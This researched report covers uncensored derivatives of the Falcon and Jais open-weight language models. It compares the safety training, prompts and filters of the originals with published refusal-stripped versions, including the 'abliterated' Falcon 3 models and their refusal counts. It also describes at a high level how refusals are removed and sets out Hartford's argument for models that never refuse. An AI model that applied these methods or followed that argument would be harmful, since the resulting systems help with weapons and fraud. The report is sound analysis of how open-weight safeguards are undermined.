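# Uncensored versions of the open Falcon and Jais language models

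## Falcon, Jais and what it means to release a model's weights

Falcon and Jais are families of large language models (the systems behind chatbots) from the United Arab Emirates. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research body in Abu Dhabi, makes Falcon. Jais is an Arabic and English family that began as a joint project of the Abu Dhabi company Inception, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) and the American hardware company Cerebras. Since 2023 the makers have let anyone download and alter most Falcon and Jais models. Some people have published versions of Falcon that are meant never to refuse a request, usually labelled "uncensored". No published uncensored version of Jais has turned up.

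### Weights, base models and refusals

A language model is, for practical purposes, a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are set during training. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a stretch of text, and the training software compares the guess with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next guess. Falcon 40B has 40 billion weights. According to *Falcon Ascends*, a news item from its launch, TII trained it on one trillion tokens, 820 billion of them from a curated crawl of the web. The software that runs such a file is generic and free, so anyone with the weights effectively has the model.

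That first and most expensive stage produces a base model, which only continues text. The model page for TII's *Falcon-180B* describes it as "raw, pretrained" and recommends further training for most uses. The page's sample code shows how a base model is used. Its prompt describes a character who is obsessed with giraffes, adds a greeting to that character from someone called Daniel, and stops where the reply should come. The model hasn't been trained to answer questions, but it supplies the reply because that is how such a script would continue.

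An instruct or chat model is a base model that has been trained further, for a much shorter time, on example requests and good replies. For one generation of Jais models, Hugging Face's *Jais Family Model Card* mentions a curated mix of Arabic and English instruction data. Developers usually include some harmful requests paired with polite refusals (replies that decline the request), and the model learns to refuse such requests.

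The habit is stored in the same numbers as the model's knowledge of grammar and geography, and the file contains no separate filter. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can add a filter to screen messages, watch for misuse, close accounts and swap in a corrected model overnight. None of this works on downloaded weights, because the model runs on somebody else's machine, possibly with no internet connection, and its maker never sees the requests.

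The owner of that machine can also change the weights, which can weaken or remove refusals that came from training. Alternatively, they can start from the base model and train it to chat using examples that contain no refusals. An uncensored derivative is a published model built from another model's weights and intended not to refuse. If its maker started from an instruct model that did refuse, it is more precisely a refusal-stripped model. The distinction matters for Falcon and Jais because their makers have often published the base model alongside the chat model, and a base model has very little refusal behavior to remove.

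An open-weight model is one whose weights others can download, run and alter, whatever its licence permits. The word "open" alone is ambiguous, as MBZUAI (2026) points out in announcing K2 Horizon, a set of models it released with their training data, code and methods. It observes that most releases described as open include only the weights. A scientist who wants to reproduce a result can fairly object to that, but the weights are enough for someone who only wants a model that no longer refuses.

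### Model hubs and compressed copies

Most people get weights from a model hub, such as Hugging Face or Ollama, where anyone can publish or download models. On Hugging Face, each model has a page with a description, the files, the licence name and a count of recent downloads. The page can also show the model's family tree. For example, the page for TII's *Falcon-H1-3B-Instruct* names the base model TII made it from. Account holders can also upload altered versions of other people's models to the same site as the originals.

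A developer can restrict who downloads a model from its own page. To access Falcon-180B's files, for example, a user has to log in and accept the licence and an acceptable use policy. But these restrictions apply only to TII's copy. Once a user has the files, TII has no technical means of recalling them, and deleting the page would not delete the user's copy.

Size is often the bigger obstacle. Models are commonly distributed at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, so Falcon-180B's 180 billion parameters take up 360 gigabytes. TII recommends at least 400 gigabytes of memory to run it, or roughly eight data-centre graphics processors, which very few individuals own. A compressed copy stores the parameters less precisely, which somewhat reduces the model's quality. At four bits per parameter, Falcon-180B shrinks to about 90 gigabytes, still too much for most people's computers. A model with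 7 billion parameters shrinks from 14 gigabytes to about 3.5 and fits on an ordinary laptop.

Compression lets more people run a model, altered or not. It is routine and is not aimed at refusals. TII itself publishes its Falcon-H1 models in a format that people use to run models on their own computers.

Download counts give a rough sense of how much size matters. Hugging Face showed 60 downloads in a month for Falcon-180B and 4,486 for the 3-billion-parameter Falcon-H1 instruct model. That comparison is not clean, since the small model is also nearly two years newer. The older Jais models make a better one. On Inception's *Jais Former Releases*, a list of its superseded models, the 13-billion-parameter chat model had about 8,150 downloads, and the last 30-billion-parameter chat model had 33. (These counts leave out copies that people pass on elsewhere.)

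### Who makes the models, and why they release them

TII is the applied research arm of Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council. *Falcon Ascends* reports that with the first Falcon release, TII initially wanted a 10 percent fee from users whose commercial applications earned more than $1 million, but quickly switched to Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence.

TII's stated reasons for openness have been fairly general. *TII Launches Falcon Reasoning*, a press release carried by City AM, cites a commitment to transparency and collaboration, and in it TII's chief researcher, Hakim Hacid, says the model lets the community build smarter and faster systems. Faisal Al Bannai, the research council's secretary general, adds a national motive in Al Bayan's report on the newest Falcon models, *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026). He argues that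 having these capabilities in the UAE leaves the country free to develop them and set its own priorities. That argument supports building a model more clearly than it supports letting everyone else download it.

The case for releasing Jais has more to do with language. Model developers have given Arabic far less attention than English, and the Jais developers say in the model card that they hope the release will speed up research on Arabic. Preslav Nakov, a professor at MBZUAI, makes a similar argument about Jais 2 in Khaleej Times' *UAE launches largest Arabic AI model; here's what Jais 2 can do*. He describes open weights as essential for local innovation and says that Arabic models built in the region ensure representation and cultural fit.

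MBZUAI's president, Eric Xing, goes further, arguing that progress depends on being able to examine, build upon and improve the technology, "not simply access it through an API" (a connection to the maker's servers). The access needed to improve a model is also enough to remove its refusals, so a developer that publishes ordinary weights cannot allow one without the other.

The corporate names behind Jais have changed, which makes its releases harder to trace. Inception belongs to the Abu Dhabi group G42. According to Middle East AI News' *G42 relaunches Inception with family of 20 open-source Jais AI models*, G42 merged Inception with two sister businesses to form Core42, then relaunched Inception the following year. It is now called Inception42. Cerebras, whose hardware trained Jais 2, is no longer credited. *Talking your language* (Arafa, 2026) names only MBZUAI and Inception42 as the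 developers of Jais 3.

### The main releases

In the table, "B" stands for billions of parameters, "both" means the makers published a base model and a chat model, and a dash marks a detail not established.

| Release | Date | Sizes | Base, chat or both | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B and 40B | May 2023 | 7B, 40B | Both | Apache 2.0 |
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 180B | Both | Falcon-180B TII License |
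| Falcon 2 | May 2024 | 11B | Base, plus a version that reads images | TII Falcon License 2.0 |
| Falcon Mamba | August 2024 | 7B | Both | TII Falcon-Mamba License 2.0 |
| Falcon 3 | December 2024 | 1B, 3B, 7B, 10B | Both | TII Falcon-LLM License 2.0 |
| Falcon-H1 | May 2025 | 0.5B to 34B | Both | Falcon-LLM License |
| Falcon-H1R | January 2026 | 7B | Chat (a reasoning model) | Falcon TII License |
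| Falcon-H1 Arabic | January 2026 | 3B, 7B, 34B | — | — |
| Falcon-Emirati | October 2026 | 7B | Chat, on TII's own platform | — |
| Jais 13B | August 2023 | 13B | Both | Apache 2.0 |
| Jais 30B | November 2023 (first version) | 30B | Both | Apache 2.0 |
| Jais family and Jais-adapted | 2024 | Eight sizes, 590 million to 70B | Both | Apache 2.0 |
| Jais 2 | December 2025 | 8B, 70B | Chat | — |
| Jais 3 | October 2026 | Six sizes, 0.9B to 375B | — | — |

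Falcon Mamba is named after Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, the design behind most language models. Falcon-H1 combines the two. The 2024 Jais release contained 20 models of two kinds. Inception trained the "Jais family" models from scratch and made the "Jais-adapted" ones by training Meta's Llama 2 further, so the adapted models are themselves derivatives of Meta's weights. For Jais 2, the makers went back to training from scratch at both sizes (Jais Team, *Jais 2*, 2025). *Inception, Cerebras and MBZUAI release Jais 2 Arabic LLM* (Middle East AI News) lists two models for download, both of them chat models.

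Emarat Al Youm's *«جيس 3».. منظومة ذكاء اصطناعي للكلام والكتابة والوكلاء بـ «العربية»* (2026) reports that Jais 3 consists of six open language models and a separate speech model, all built on K2 Horizon, a set of models that MBZUAI had released a month earlier under Apache 2.0. The models underneath Jais 3 are therefore already public, along with their training data and recipes, which matters to anyone worried about uncensored copies of it.

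TII may not release the weights of Falcon-Emirati, the model it built on Falcon-H1 Arabic for the Emirati dialect. Al Bayan reports that users will access it through TII's Falcon Chat platform and doesn't mention downloadable weights. If TII keeps the weights private, it will retain the controls it would lose by letting people download them.

### Where the models stand now

Falcon-40B scored slightly higher than Meta's LLaMA on Hugging Face's leaderboard of open models in 2023. A few months later, TII described Falcon-180B on its model page as the best open-access model available. That claim is still on the page, but it is out of date.

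The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single capability score. Its page on *Falcon 2 11B* gives the model 110 points, against 167 for the best model tracked, and ranks it 225th of 257. When Falcon 2 was new, it ranked 33rd of the 61 models tracked at the time. TII's flagship of September 2023, which judging by the date is Falcon-180B, scores 112. So within eight months TII had nearly matched its largest model with one a sixteenth of the size.

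The later Falcons are better than this, but TII has published nothing close to 180 billion parameters since 2023, and it compares its models mostly with others of similar size. Falcon-H1-3B was a respectable small model for the spring of 2025. On the 24 tests that TII reports for it, it beats Alibaba's slightly larger Qwen3-4B on 13 and loses on 11. It does well on general knowledge but loses on most of the harder mathematics and much of the coding.

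TII makes bolder claims about performance in Arabic. Middle East AI News' *TII announces new Arabic AI model family* reports that Falcon-H1 Arabic outperformed Meta's Llama-3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B in TII's own evaluation. Beating models at least twice its size is a real achievement, but both date from 2024, and TII published the comparison in January 2026.

Jais 3 is the only release in either family that includes a model similar in size to today's large open-weight models. MBZUAI says it built the underlying 375-billion-parameter K2 Horizon model "to compete with leading open-weight models", which is a goal rather than a reported result. It makes firmer claims for the smaller models, reporting that the three smallest K2 Horizon models set a new state of the art for their sizes. According to Emarat Al Youm, the makers' own tests also put the small and medium Jais 3 models ahead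 of the open models they chose for comparison.

These differences affect what an uncensored derivative can do, because removing a model's refusals does not add knowledge or skill. An uncensored copy of a 2023 Falcon may answer everything, but it is no more capable than the original. An uncensored copy of Falcon-H1 would be considerably more useful, for good or ill, and an uncensored copy of the largest Jais 3 model would be more useful still, if its owner had the hardware to run it.

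## What safeguards the released weights contained

Someone who downloads a Jais or Falcon chat model gets the safeguards its maker trained into the weights, and often no others. The first Jais chatbot had three kinds of safeguard, but only one necessarily comes with the download.

Safety training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests or answer them safely, is part of the weights. A safety prompt is a set of standing instructions that the chat software places before the user's message. It is text and not part of the weights, so whoever runs the model decides whether to include it. Filters that screen messages remain on the maker's servers.

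| Safeguard | Where it is | Jais-13b-chat (2023) | Jais 2 8B (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | In the weights | Comes with the download | Comes with the download |
| Safety prompt | In the text sent to the model | In the model page's sample code, easy to leave out | In the research paper, not on the model page |
| Filters | On the maker's servers | Not in the download | None described |

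### Jais-13b-chat

The first Jais chat model is the best example because its makers documented all three. *Jais and Jais-chat* (Sahu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) reports that the team trained the base model on nearly 10 million pairs of requests and replies, then trained it further for safety. The safety data came mainly from DoNotAnswer, a set of about 6,000 questions designed to provoke harmful output, each paired with a harmless reply. The team used the set in both English and Arabic translation, and added about 1,000 Arabic examples on religion and politics from websites. The total was roughly 13,000 safety examples, or one for every 750 ordinary ones.

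Even this small amount of safety training changed how the model behaved. The paper prints the model's replies to five requests before and after the training. Before, the model offered a list when someone asked how to kill as many people as possible with one dollar, and it began a step-by-step answer to a question about laundering money. Afterwards it refused both. It also refused to explain how the user's mother had avoided paying taxes, which could have had a legal answer. These are selected examples, so they show that the training had an effect but not how reliable it was.

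The safety prompt for Inception's *Jais-13b-chat* is in the sample code on its model page. The English version is nearly 300 words long. It states the model's name and makers, then forbids, among much else, illegal content, adult content, misinformation, and medical, legal or financial advice. It includes the line "Stay positive and do not say bad things about anything." Inception advises users to follow the prompt to get the performance it saw in its own testing, but users can shorten or remove it by changing the code.

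The version that Inception hosted had a slightly different prompt, with an extra instruction to refuse to write verses from the Quran. It also filtered messages with two classifiers that Sahu and colleagues built, one for offensive language and one for hate speech. If a message triggered either, the user received a refusal and the message never reached Jais. On 1,000 test examples, the offensive-language classifier was right 94.8% of the time and the hate-speech classifier 96.6%. The second figure somewhat overstates the classifier's performance, because its F1 score, which combines how much hate speech it catches with how often its alarms are correct, was only 81%. The team also added a keyword filter for obscene words.

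These filters mostly targeted rude language. A politely worded request for dangerous help would probably have passed through all of them, leaving the prompt and the safety training as the remaining safeguards. A downloader who went without the filters therefore lost a good deal of protection against abuse and obscenity, but much less against the requests that worry safety researchers most. Sahu and colleagues describe the released model's safeguards as not foolproof and urge anyone deploying it to do more safety testing first.

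### Safety training in Jais 2

Two years later, the Jais team put far more safety work into the weights. The *Jais 2* paper describes two collections of safety data. For one, the team pooled 30 public datasets of offensive and inoffensive Arabic, about 205,000 samples. Another AI model then explained why each sentence was or wasn't offensive. The team removed samples where the model's classification differed from the original label, which left 136,393. This data teaches Jais 2 to recognize and explain offensive language, but doesn't directly teach it to refuse requests.

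The other collection is closer to what people usually mean by safety training. It consists of about 116,000 synthetic (machine-written) pairs of questions and answers, roughly nine times as many safety examples as in 2023. They cover 30 types of risk. Five are general:

- misinformation
- harms from the way people relate to chatbots, such as relying on them too much
- malicious uses
- discriminatory, toxic or hateful content
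- information hazards, such as leaks of private data

The other 25 are regional and include electoral corruption, megaprojects, labor migration, revolutions and assassinations. About 50,000 of the pairs are general and 66,000 are regional, so more than half of this safety data concerns politics, society and history in the Arab world.

For each type of risk, the team wrote guidelines for the model that generated the data. The questions had to be challenging or accusatory, and the answers had to be safe and appropriate. Answers about territorial disputes should be balanced, "fairly represent the country's legal, historical, or strategic claims" and favor diplomacy. Answers about social inequality should mention relevant government programs and warn about resentment and disunity, but also support the views of marginalized groups where data backs them up. Under both sets of guidelines, the model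 had to refuse if it couldn't follow them safely and accurately.

Judging by these two lists, the regional data mostly trains the model to answer carefully, with refusal as a fallback, whereas the 2023 examples about killing and money laundering were meant to train it to refuse.

### How Jais 2 and Falcon-H1 did in testing

The Jais team tested its models, and several competitors, on the Arabic LLM Safeguard Evaluation, a benchmark of about 5,800 prompts that Ashraf and colleagues published in 2025. Roughly 2,700 are general prompts that translators adapted from a Chinese dataset, changing details such as names. The other 3,100 are regional prompts written by 22 native Arabic speakers. An AI model judges whether each answer is safe. It scores answers to the regional prompts twice, once from a governmental perspective and once from an oppositional one.

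The table shows the percentage of answers that the judge marked unsafe, calculated from the results in *Jais 2*. Lower is better.

| Model | General | Regional (governmental) | Regional (oppositional) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jais family 13B chat (2024) | 23.0 | 17.3 | 5.1 |
| Jais-adapted 70B chat (2024) | 19.4 | 9.5 | 2.3 |
| Jais 2 8B | 19.2 | 9.8 | 5.0 |
| Jais 2 70B | 17.2 | 11.3 | 6.7 |
| Falcon-H1 7B | 18.6 | 15.2 | 7.3 |
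| Falcon-H1 34B | 20.1 | 16.2 | 6.4 |
| Jais 2 8B with safety prompt | 15.5 | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Jais 2 70B with safety prompt | 12.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

On the general prompts, Jais 2 70B gave 469 unsafe answers and Falcon-H1 34B gave 549. Going by the order in which the paper lists the risks, most of these involved malicious uses (268 for Jais and 385 for Falcon), and Falcon gave fewer unsafe answers than Jais on the other risks, 164 against 201. Neither model did especially well compared with Google's much smaller Gemma 2 9B, which gave 285.

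The results for Jais 2's new training data are also a little disappointing. The 8B model is clearly safer than the older 13B model. But at 70B, the older Jais-adapted model gave fewer unsafe answers to regional prompts under both scoring methods, even though Jais 2's training included 66,000 regional examples. The new 70B model did better only on general prompts, by about two percentage points.

Jais 2 also had an advantage on this benchmark. Its developers used the benchmark's categories as the starting point for their training data, and two of the benchmark's authors, Yuxia Wang and Preslav Nakov, worked on Jais 2. There is no sign that the team trained on the test questions, but a model trained on the benchmark's list of topics should do better on it than on an unfamiliar test.

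The Jais developers also changed the scoring. The judge scores each reply using a short list of questions. For regional prompts, the first question was originally whether the tested model refused to answer. When the developers checked a random sample by hand, they found that many of the answers marked unsafe were harmless. They rewrote the question so that a reply also passes if it is an "unbiased, politically correct response" that attacks none of the parties it mentions. They then replaced GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5 as the judge.

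The complaint behind this change is reasonable, since a calm, factual answer about labor migration isn't dangerous just because the model didn't refuse. But the new question favors the kind of answer the team had trained Jais 2 to give. The team doesn't report how many answers it checked by hand, or how the models would have scored under the old question, so its regional results can't be compared with earlier results on the same benchmark. The general results are more reliable, because the rewritten question applies only to regional prompts and GPT-5 judged every model in the comparison.

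The paper includes another test, AraSafe, in which models only have to label prompts as safe or harmful. Falcon-H1 34B labeled 93.7% correctly and Jais 2 70B labeled 88.3%. The Falcon model was better at recognizing harmful requests, even though it gave more unsafe answers to the benchmark's general prompts. A model can be good at recognizing harmful requests without being good at declining them.

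### Where Falcon's refusals come from

Falcon fared much better in a test by researchers outside both development teams. In *SalamahBench*, Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) gave 8,270 harmful prompts in Modern Standard Arabic to several models, including Jais 2 8B and Falcon-H1R, TII's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. An automated grader, Qwen3Guard, labelled the replies.

| Result | Jais 2 8B | Falcon-H1R 7B |
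|---|---|---|
| Refused | 64.5% | 94.6% |
| Unsafe | 13.5% | 4.1% |
| Unsafe or "controversial" | 24.3% | 5.6% |
| Unsafe or "controversial", weapons prompts only | 32.0% | 3.5% |

The 231 weapons prompts concern weapons of mass destruction. Jais 2 did worst on requests involving copyright and other intellectual property, where the grader flagged 69% of its answers. There were only 166 such prompts, so they explain little of the overall gap. Two other graders also rated Jais 2 as less safe than Falcon-H1R.

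Qwen3Guard agreed with human labels 84.7% of the time on replies from other models, which is decent but leaves room for error. Grading mistakes alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large. The more serious limitation is that every prompt in the benchmark is harmful, so a model that refused everything, even harmless requests, would get a perfect score. Abdelnasser and colleagues recognize this and don't treat a high refusal rate as proof of good safety training. They also ran all the models under the same conditions, so Jais 2 presumably ran without its safety prompt.

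In the Jais team's own test, Jais 2 8B and Falcon-H1 7B had given unsafe answers to general prompts at similar rates, 19.2% and 18.6%. Falcon-H1R is a newer model that reasons before it answers, and the two tests used different prompts and graders. Its better result could come from additional safety training, the reasoning, or the change of test, and these results aren't enough to tell which.

They also can't show how TII got its models to refuse. A developer can train refusals deliberately, as the Jais team did, but a model can also learn to refuse by accident, for example from training examples written by another chatbot that include refusals. Similarly, Abdelnasser and colleagues argue that Arabic-capable models, among which they count Falcon and Jais, often inherit their safety behavior indirectly from multilingual or English-centered training data. This doesn't describe Jais 2 well,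 given its 116,000 purpose-made examples. It may describe Falcon better, but their test looks only at how the model behaves, so it can't confirm this.

Both tests also leave out the earlier Falcon models. They cover Falcon-H1 and Falcon-H1R, from 2025 and 2026, but not the instruct models of Falcon 7B, 40B, 180B, Mamba or Falcon 3. A high refusal rate in Falcon-H1R is no evidence that the 2023 models refused much, so it doesn't show what an uncensored version of an early Falcon removed.

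### Political caution

The makers of Jais have from the beginning treated both refusing to help with a weapon and avoiding political arguments as safety, though they are different kinds of caution. In 2023, Sahu and colleagues included examples meant to teach the model to avoid sensitive discussions of religion and politics. With Jais 2, political caution became the larger part of safety.

The scoring of the regional prompts rewards more than caution. *Jais 2* prints the four questions the judge must answer for the "regional issues" category. One asks whether the response confirms "the country's narrative" and affirms its sovereign rights and historical claims, especially in disputes over resources and borders. Another asks whether the response emphasizes protecting national interests. An accurate answer that a country has a weak claim to some territory would do badly on the first of these.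 It is also hard to see how a model can confirm one country's narrative in a border dispute and remain unbiased, as the rewritten opening question requires.

The oppositional scoring apparently doesn't balance this out in this category. Every model has the same number of unsafe answers under both kinds of scoring, which suggests that the judge used the same questions for both. The effect on the totals is small, since this is one category of eight and accounts for 35 of Jais 2 70B's 351 unsafe answers under governmental scoring. The approach came from the benchmark. The Jais team reports changing only the first of the benchmark's scoring questions, and it kept a definition of "safe" that includes agreeing with a government.

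The Jais 2 safety prompt has a similar slant, at least in Arabic. The Arabic version requires complete neutrality on political and cultural subjects, with brief, general answers that don't mention any parties or points of view. The English version has no such rule. It is more specific about physical and criminal dangers, listing explosives, toxic agents, weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, while the Arabic version has a general ban on information that could cause harm or break the law. An Arabic speaker who asks about a disputed election would probably get a vaguer answer than an English speaker would.

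This helps explain why the safety prompt reduced Jais 2 70B's unsafe answers much more on regional prompts than on general ones. On regional prompts, the rate of unsafe answers fell from 11.3% to 0.9% under governmental scoring and from 6.7% to 0.2% under oppositional scoring. On general prompts, which include the requests for dangerous help, it fell only from 17.2% to 12.0%, a cut of about 30%. (The paper reports an overall reduction of more than two-thirds, but the averages in its table give 63%.) An answer that names no parties can't attack any of them, so the near-perfect regional scores may partly reflect how little the answers say.

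People who download Jais 2 8B don't get this prompt unless they look for it. The model page for Inception's *Jais-2-8B-Chat* lists inappropriate uses, but the only instruction in its sample code is one line telling the model to reply in Arabic, formally and clearly. The rows without a safety prompt are therefore the best guide to how the downloaded model behaves. In those rows, about one in five of the unaltered model's answers to the benchmark's general prompts is unsafe.

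Abdelnasser and colleagues drew some of their prompts from the same benchmark that the Jais team used, but they classified its political, historical and human rights topics as not harmful in themselves. On that view, much of Jais 2's regional training is editorial policy rather than safety. Someone might have good reasons to remove it, such as wanting to write about a revolution without a chatbot glossing over the details. Removing the model's refusals would be a poor way to do this. Much of the political caution lies in how Jais 2 answers, so it could well remain, while the model became more willing to help with weapons and fraud.

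## Which uncensored derivatives were published

People have published uncensored versions of at least two generations of Falcon. In 2023 a developer trained the 7B and 40B base models to chat without teaching them to refuse. Around the end of 2024 another publisher suppressed refusals in the four Falcon 3 instruct models.

| Started from | What the maker did | Date | Licence label |
|---|---|---|---|
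| Falcon 40B (base) | Trained it to chat without refusals | By June 3, 2023 | Apache 2.0 |
| Falcon 7B (base) | Trained it to chat without refusals | By July 17, 2023 | Apache 2.0 |
| Falcon 3 1B Instruct | Suppressed its refusals | By late December 2024 | falcon-llm-license |
| Falcon 3 3B Instruct | Suppressed its refusals | About December 2024 | falcon-llm-license |
| Falcon 3 7B Instruct | Suppressed its refusals | Probably about the same time | falcon-llm-license |
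| Falcon 3 10B Instruct | Suppressed its refusals | Probably about the same time | — |
| Falcon 3 3B Instruct (another maker) | Suppressed its refusals | Late 2025 or after | — |

Makers of uncensored derivatives generally either train a model on examples without refusals or edit its weights to suppress refusals. Jailbreaking, by contrast, uses a cleverly worded prompt to get an unaltered model to answer. Sokhansanj points out in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) that a provider may be able to patch a jailbreak, whereas an uncensored model has the change in its weights and people share it freely.

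### Hartford's Falcons

TII released Falcon-40B on May 25, 2023, according to Epoch AI's page on the model. The first uncensored version, Eric Hartford's *WizardLM-Uncensored-Falcon-40b*, was on Hugging Face by June 3. Hartford also made a 7B version, which was out by July 17, the date on a copy that ethan1278 uploaded. He has published models under his own name and as Cognitive Computations and QuixiAI.

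Both models are labeled Apache 2.0. The 40B model's label appears above *Update README.md* (distortedtimes, 2023), a small proposed edit to the model's page. The 7B model's label comes from *WizardLM-Uncensored-Falcon-7b*, a listing by the software vendor PromptLayer.

WizardLM was a chat model trained on a large set of example requests and replies. On the 40B page, QuixiAI describes the new model as WizardLM trained on top of Falcon-40B, using only part of that data. Hartford removed the replies that contained "alignment / moralizing". By alignment he means the refusals, values and opinions that a chat model picks up in training. Cognitive Computations gives the same account of the 7B model.

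In *Thank you for the amazing model!*, Hugging Face user max-fry, who had been looking for an uncensored Falcon for a while, thanked the maker for providing one. The maker replied that the model was really an uncensored WizardLM trained on the Falcon base model, not an "uncensored falcon". max-fry then asked whether Falcon-40B was already uncensored and only Falcon-40B-Instruct was censored, and the maker agreed.

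The maker was right, because Falcon-40B is a base model and Hartford had no trained refusals to remove. TII had also published an instruct version, Falcon-40B-Instruct, but Hartford didn't use it, so any refusals trained into that version would not have affected Hartford's model.

The maker also claimed that a base model is uncensored "by definition", which is slightly overstated because TII chose which web pages to train Falcon on, and leaving material out limits what a model can learn. But these gaps in knowledge are different from refusals, and further training without refusals doesn't fill them.

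Hartford discarded replies of a kind that developers usually get from ChatGPT, as he explains in *Uncensored Models*, a blog post about his WizardLM models. Models trained on such replies pick up ChatGPT's refusals, so any safeguards missing from these Falcon models were OpenAI's, not TII's. In an example he prints, the user pretends to be a spy and asks for help hiding "MEET ME TONIGHT" in a list of quotations about success, and the reply is a refusal to assist with espionage.

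Surveys of uncensored models can easily miss this distinction. Sokhansanj searched the names, tags and descriptions of models on Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored". A search like that would find Hartford's Falcons along with models whose refusals had actually been removed.

### Hartford's reasons

According to the model pages, Hartford left out refusals because he wanted a chat model with no alignment built in, so that people could add alignment "of any sort" themselves, for example as a small set of extra weights. The blog post argues at greater length for his uncensored models in general but doesn't discuss Falcon.

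Hartford's case is partly cultural. He thinks that ChatGPT reflects American popular culture, American law and progressive politics, and that other groups should be able to have models with their own values. He writes that "Muslims deserve their model" and that Christians, Democrats and Republicans do too. Preslav Nakov makes a similar case for Jais, and the first Jais chat model, with its own safety examples on religion and politics, is a fair example of what Hartford wanted.

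Jais is also a useful test of Hartford's more technical claim, that anyone who wants to choose a model's alignment must start with a chat model that has none. The Jais team worked in roughly this order, leaving safety training until last. But they did every stage themselves and published the finished model, so developers can choose a model's alignment without anyone publishing a version that lacks safeguards. Hartford's argument is stronger for people who can't afford to train the unaligned chat model themselves and need someone else to do it.

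He also argues that refusals get in the way of legitimate work. A novelist may need a character who murders people, and a curious person may want to know how a bomb works without intending to build one. He thinks a model running on his own computer should do what he wants, as his toaster does. He accepts that a popular public chatbot should refuse to explain how to make bombs or methamphetamine.

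The toaster argument is the weakest, because a toaster can't explain to its owner how to hurt someone else. Hartford deals with this by telling users on the model pages that they are responsible for what they do with the model, as they would be with a knife, gun, lighter or car. That may be a fair way to assign blame, but most countries don't rely only on owners to use guns and cars responsibly.

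Hartford set out to remove biased answers as well as refusals, and a reader commenting under the post asks whether this would just replace one bias with another. It's a good objection, because somebody has to decide which answers are biased, while refusals are fairly easy to spot. If the reader is right, Hartford's models aren't the neutral starting point he had in mind, though they may still refuse less.

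There is little public sign that people used the Falcon versions as he intended. The family tree on the 40B page lists three compressed copies and no add-ons, and the 7B page's lists a single add-on. People may have added safeguards privately, but the model works well without them, and someone who chose it because it doesn't refuse has no obvious reason to put refusals back.

### Falcon 3 with its refusals suppressed

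The Falcon 3 derivatives started from models that TII had trained as assistants. The account huihui-ai published *Falcon3-1B-Instruct-abliterated* and its 3B, 7B and 10B counterparts. Hobbyists call a model "abliterated" when its weights have been altered to suppress refusals. All four sizes are also on Ollama in a single listing, huihui_ai's *falcon3-abliterated*.

The Falcon 3 derivatives also appeared soon after the originals. TII released Falcon 3 in December 2024, and the 1B derivative was out by about December 27, when bartowski published *Falcon3-1B-Instruct-abliterated-GGUF*, a set of compressed copies of it. The upload dates for the 3B version also suggest December. The 7B and 10B versions probably appeared at about the same time, since their descriptions are nearly identical.

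On the model pages, huihui-ai calls the work "a crude, proof-of-concept implementation" and warns that the model may return an empty reply. The same sentence appears on the page for huihui-ai's *Qwen3-30B-A3B-abliterated*, made from one of Alibaba's models, so it is evidently the account's standard description of its method rather than a judgment about the Falcon models in particular.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey covering January 2024 to March 2026, attributes 192 original uncensored models to huihui-ai, 61% of them made from Chinese models. Its four Falcon models are about 2% of that output.

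Unlike Hartford, huihui-ai makes no argument for removing refusals. On the Falcon 3 pages, the account says only that it removed them. On the later Qwen3 page, it recommends the model for research and testing, warns that the model has no safety guarantees, and disclaims responsibility for the consequences of its use.

About a year after Falcon 3 came out, ChiKoi7 published another uncensored version of Falcon3-3B-Instruct, made with software that wasn't available until late 2025. It comes with a comparison to TII's original, and huihui-ai's pages have no such comparison. ChiKoi7 gave both models 100 harmful requests in each of the four languages that Falcon 3 supports and counted the refusals.

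| Language | TII's original | ChiKoi7's version |
|---|---|---|
| English | 100 | 11 |
| Spanish | 96 | 14 |
| French | 86 | 7 |
| Portuguese | 81 | 4 |

The tests of Falcon-H1 and H1R left open whether earlier Falcon instruct models refused much at all, and these figures show that this one did. TII seems to have intended this, since it lists safety data among the 1.2 million examples used to turn the base model into an assistant. In that description, which ChiKoi7 reproduces, TII doesn't say how much of the data concerned safety or whether the safety data consisted of refusals.

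The counts are rough. At least in the languages other than English, ChiKoi7 identified refusals by looking for stock phrases, such as apologies and statements that the model can't help. This method can count an apologetic but complete answer as a refusal and miss a reply that politely avoids the question. Still, such errors are unlikely to explain a drop from 100 to 11.

The results cover only the 3B model. It is reasonable to infer that the other Falcon 3 instruct models also refused harmful requests, since TII released them together, but not that the 2023 instruct versions of Falcon 7B and 40B did. Falcon 3 doesn't officially support Arabic, so none of the four sizes with refusals removed is an obvious choice for an uncensored Arabic chatbot.

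### The search for Falcon-H1 and Jais derivatives

Searches of a general web index on December 6, 2026 found no uncensored version of any Jais model. The three queries were "Jais uncensored Arabic model", "Jais abliterated" and "Jais-2-8B-Chat uncensored derivative". No query was in Arabic, and none was specific to the Jais-adapted models.

Five more queries for newer Falcon models also found nothing. Four were for uncensored versions of Falcon-H1 or H1R, and one was for Falcon Arabic. Nobody searched for uncensored versions of Falcon 180B, Falcon 2 or Falcon Mamba, so the lack of any in the record isn't evidence that none exist.

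Even for Jais, the result is only moderate evidence, because it comes from a general web index. Searching Hugging Face and Ollama themselves would be more direct. Uncensored models also disappear, so a search in December 2026 could easily miss a Jais derivative published in 2024 and later deleted. 10a Labs reports that Triangle104, the second-largest source of compressed copies in its survey, has since vanished from Hugging Face along with its models.

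The index does include some small projects. The Falcon-H1 searches returned sgsystems' *Falcon-H1-7B-FORGE-v2*, a compressed copy of TII's 7B instruct model that had 98 downloads in a month. Its maker compressed the model to fit in the memory of Apple devices, not to change what it refuses. Since the searches found this model, they would probably have found a popular uncensored Falcon-H1, but they might have missed an obscure one.

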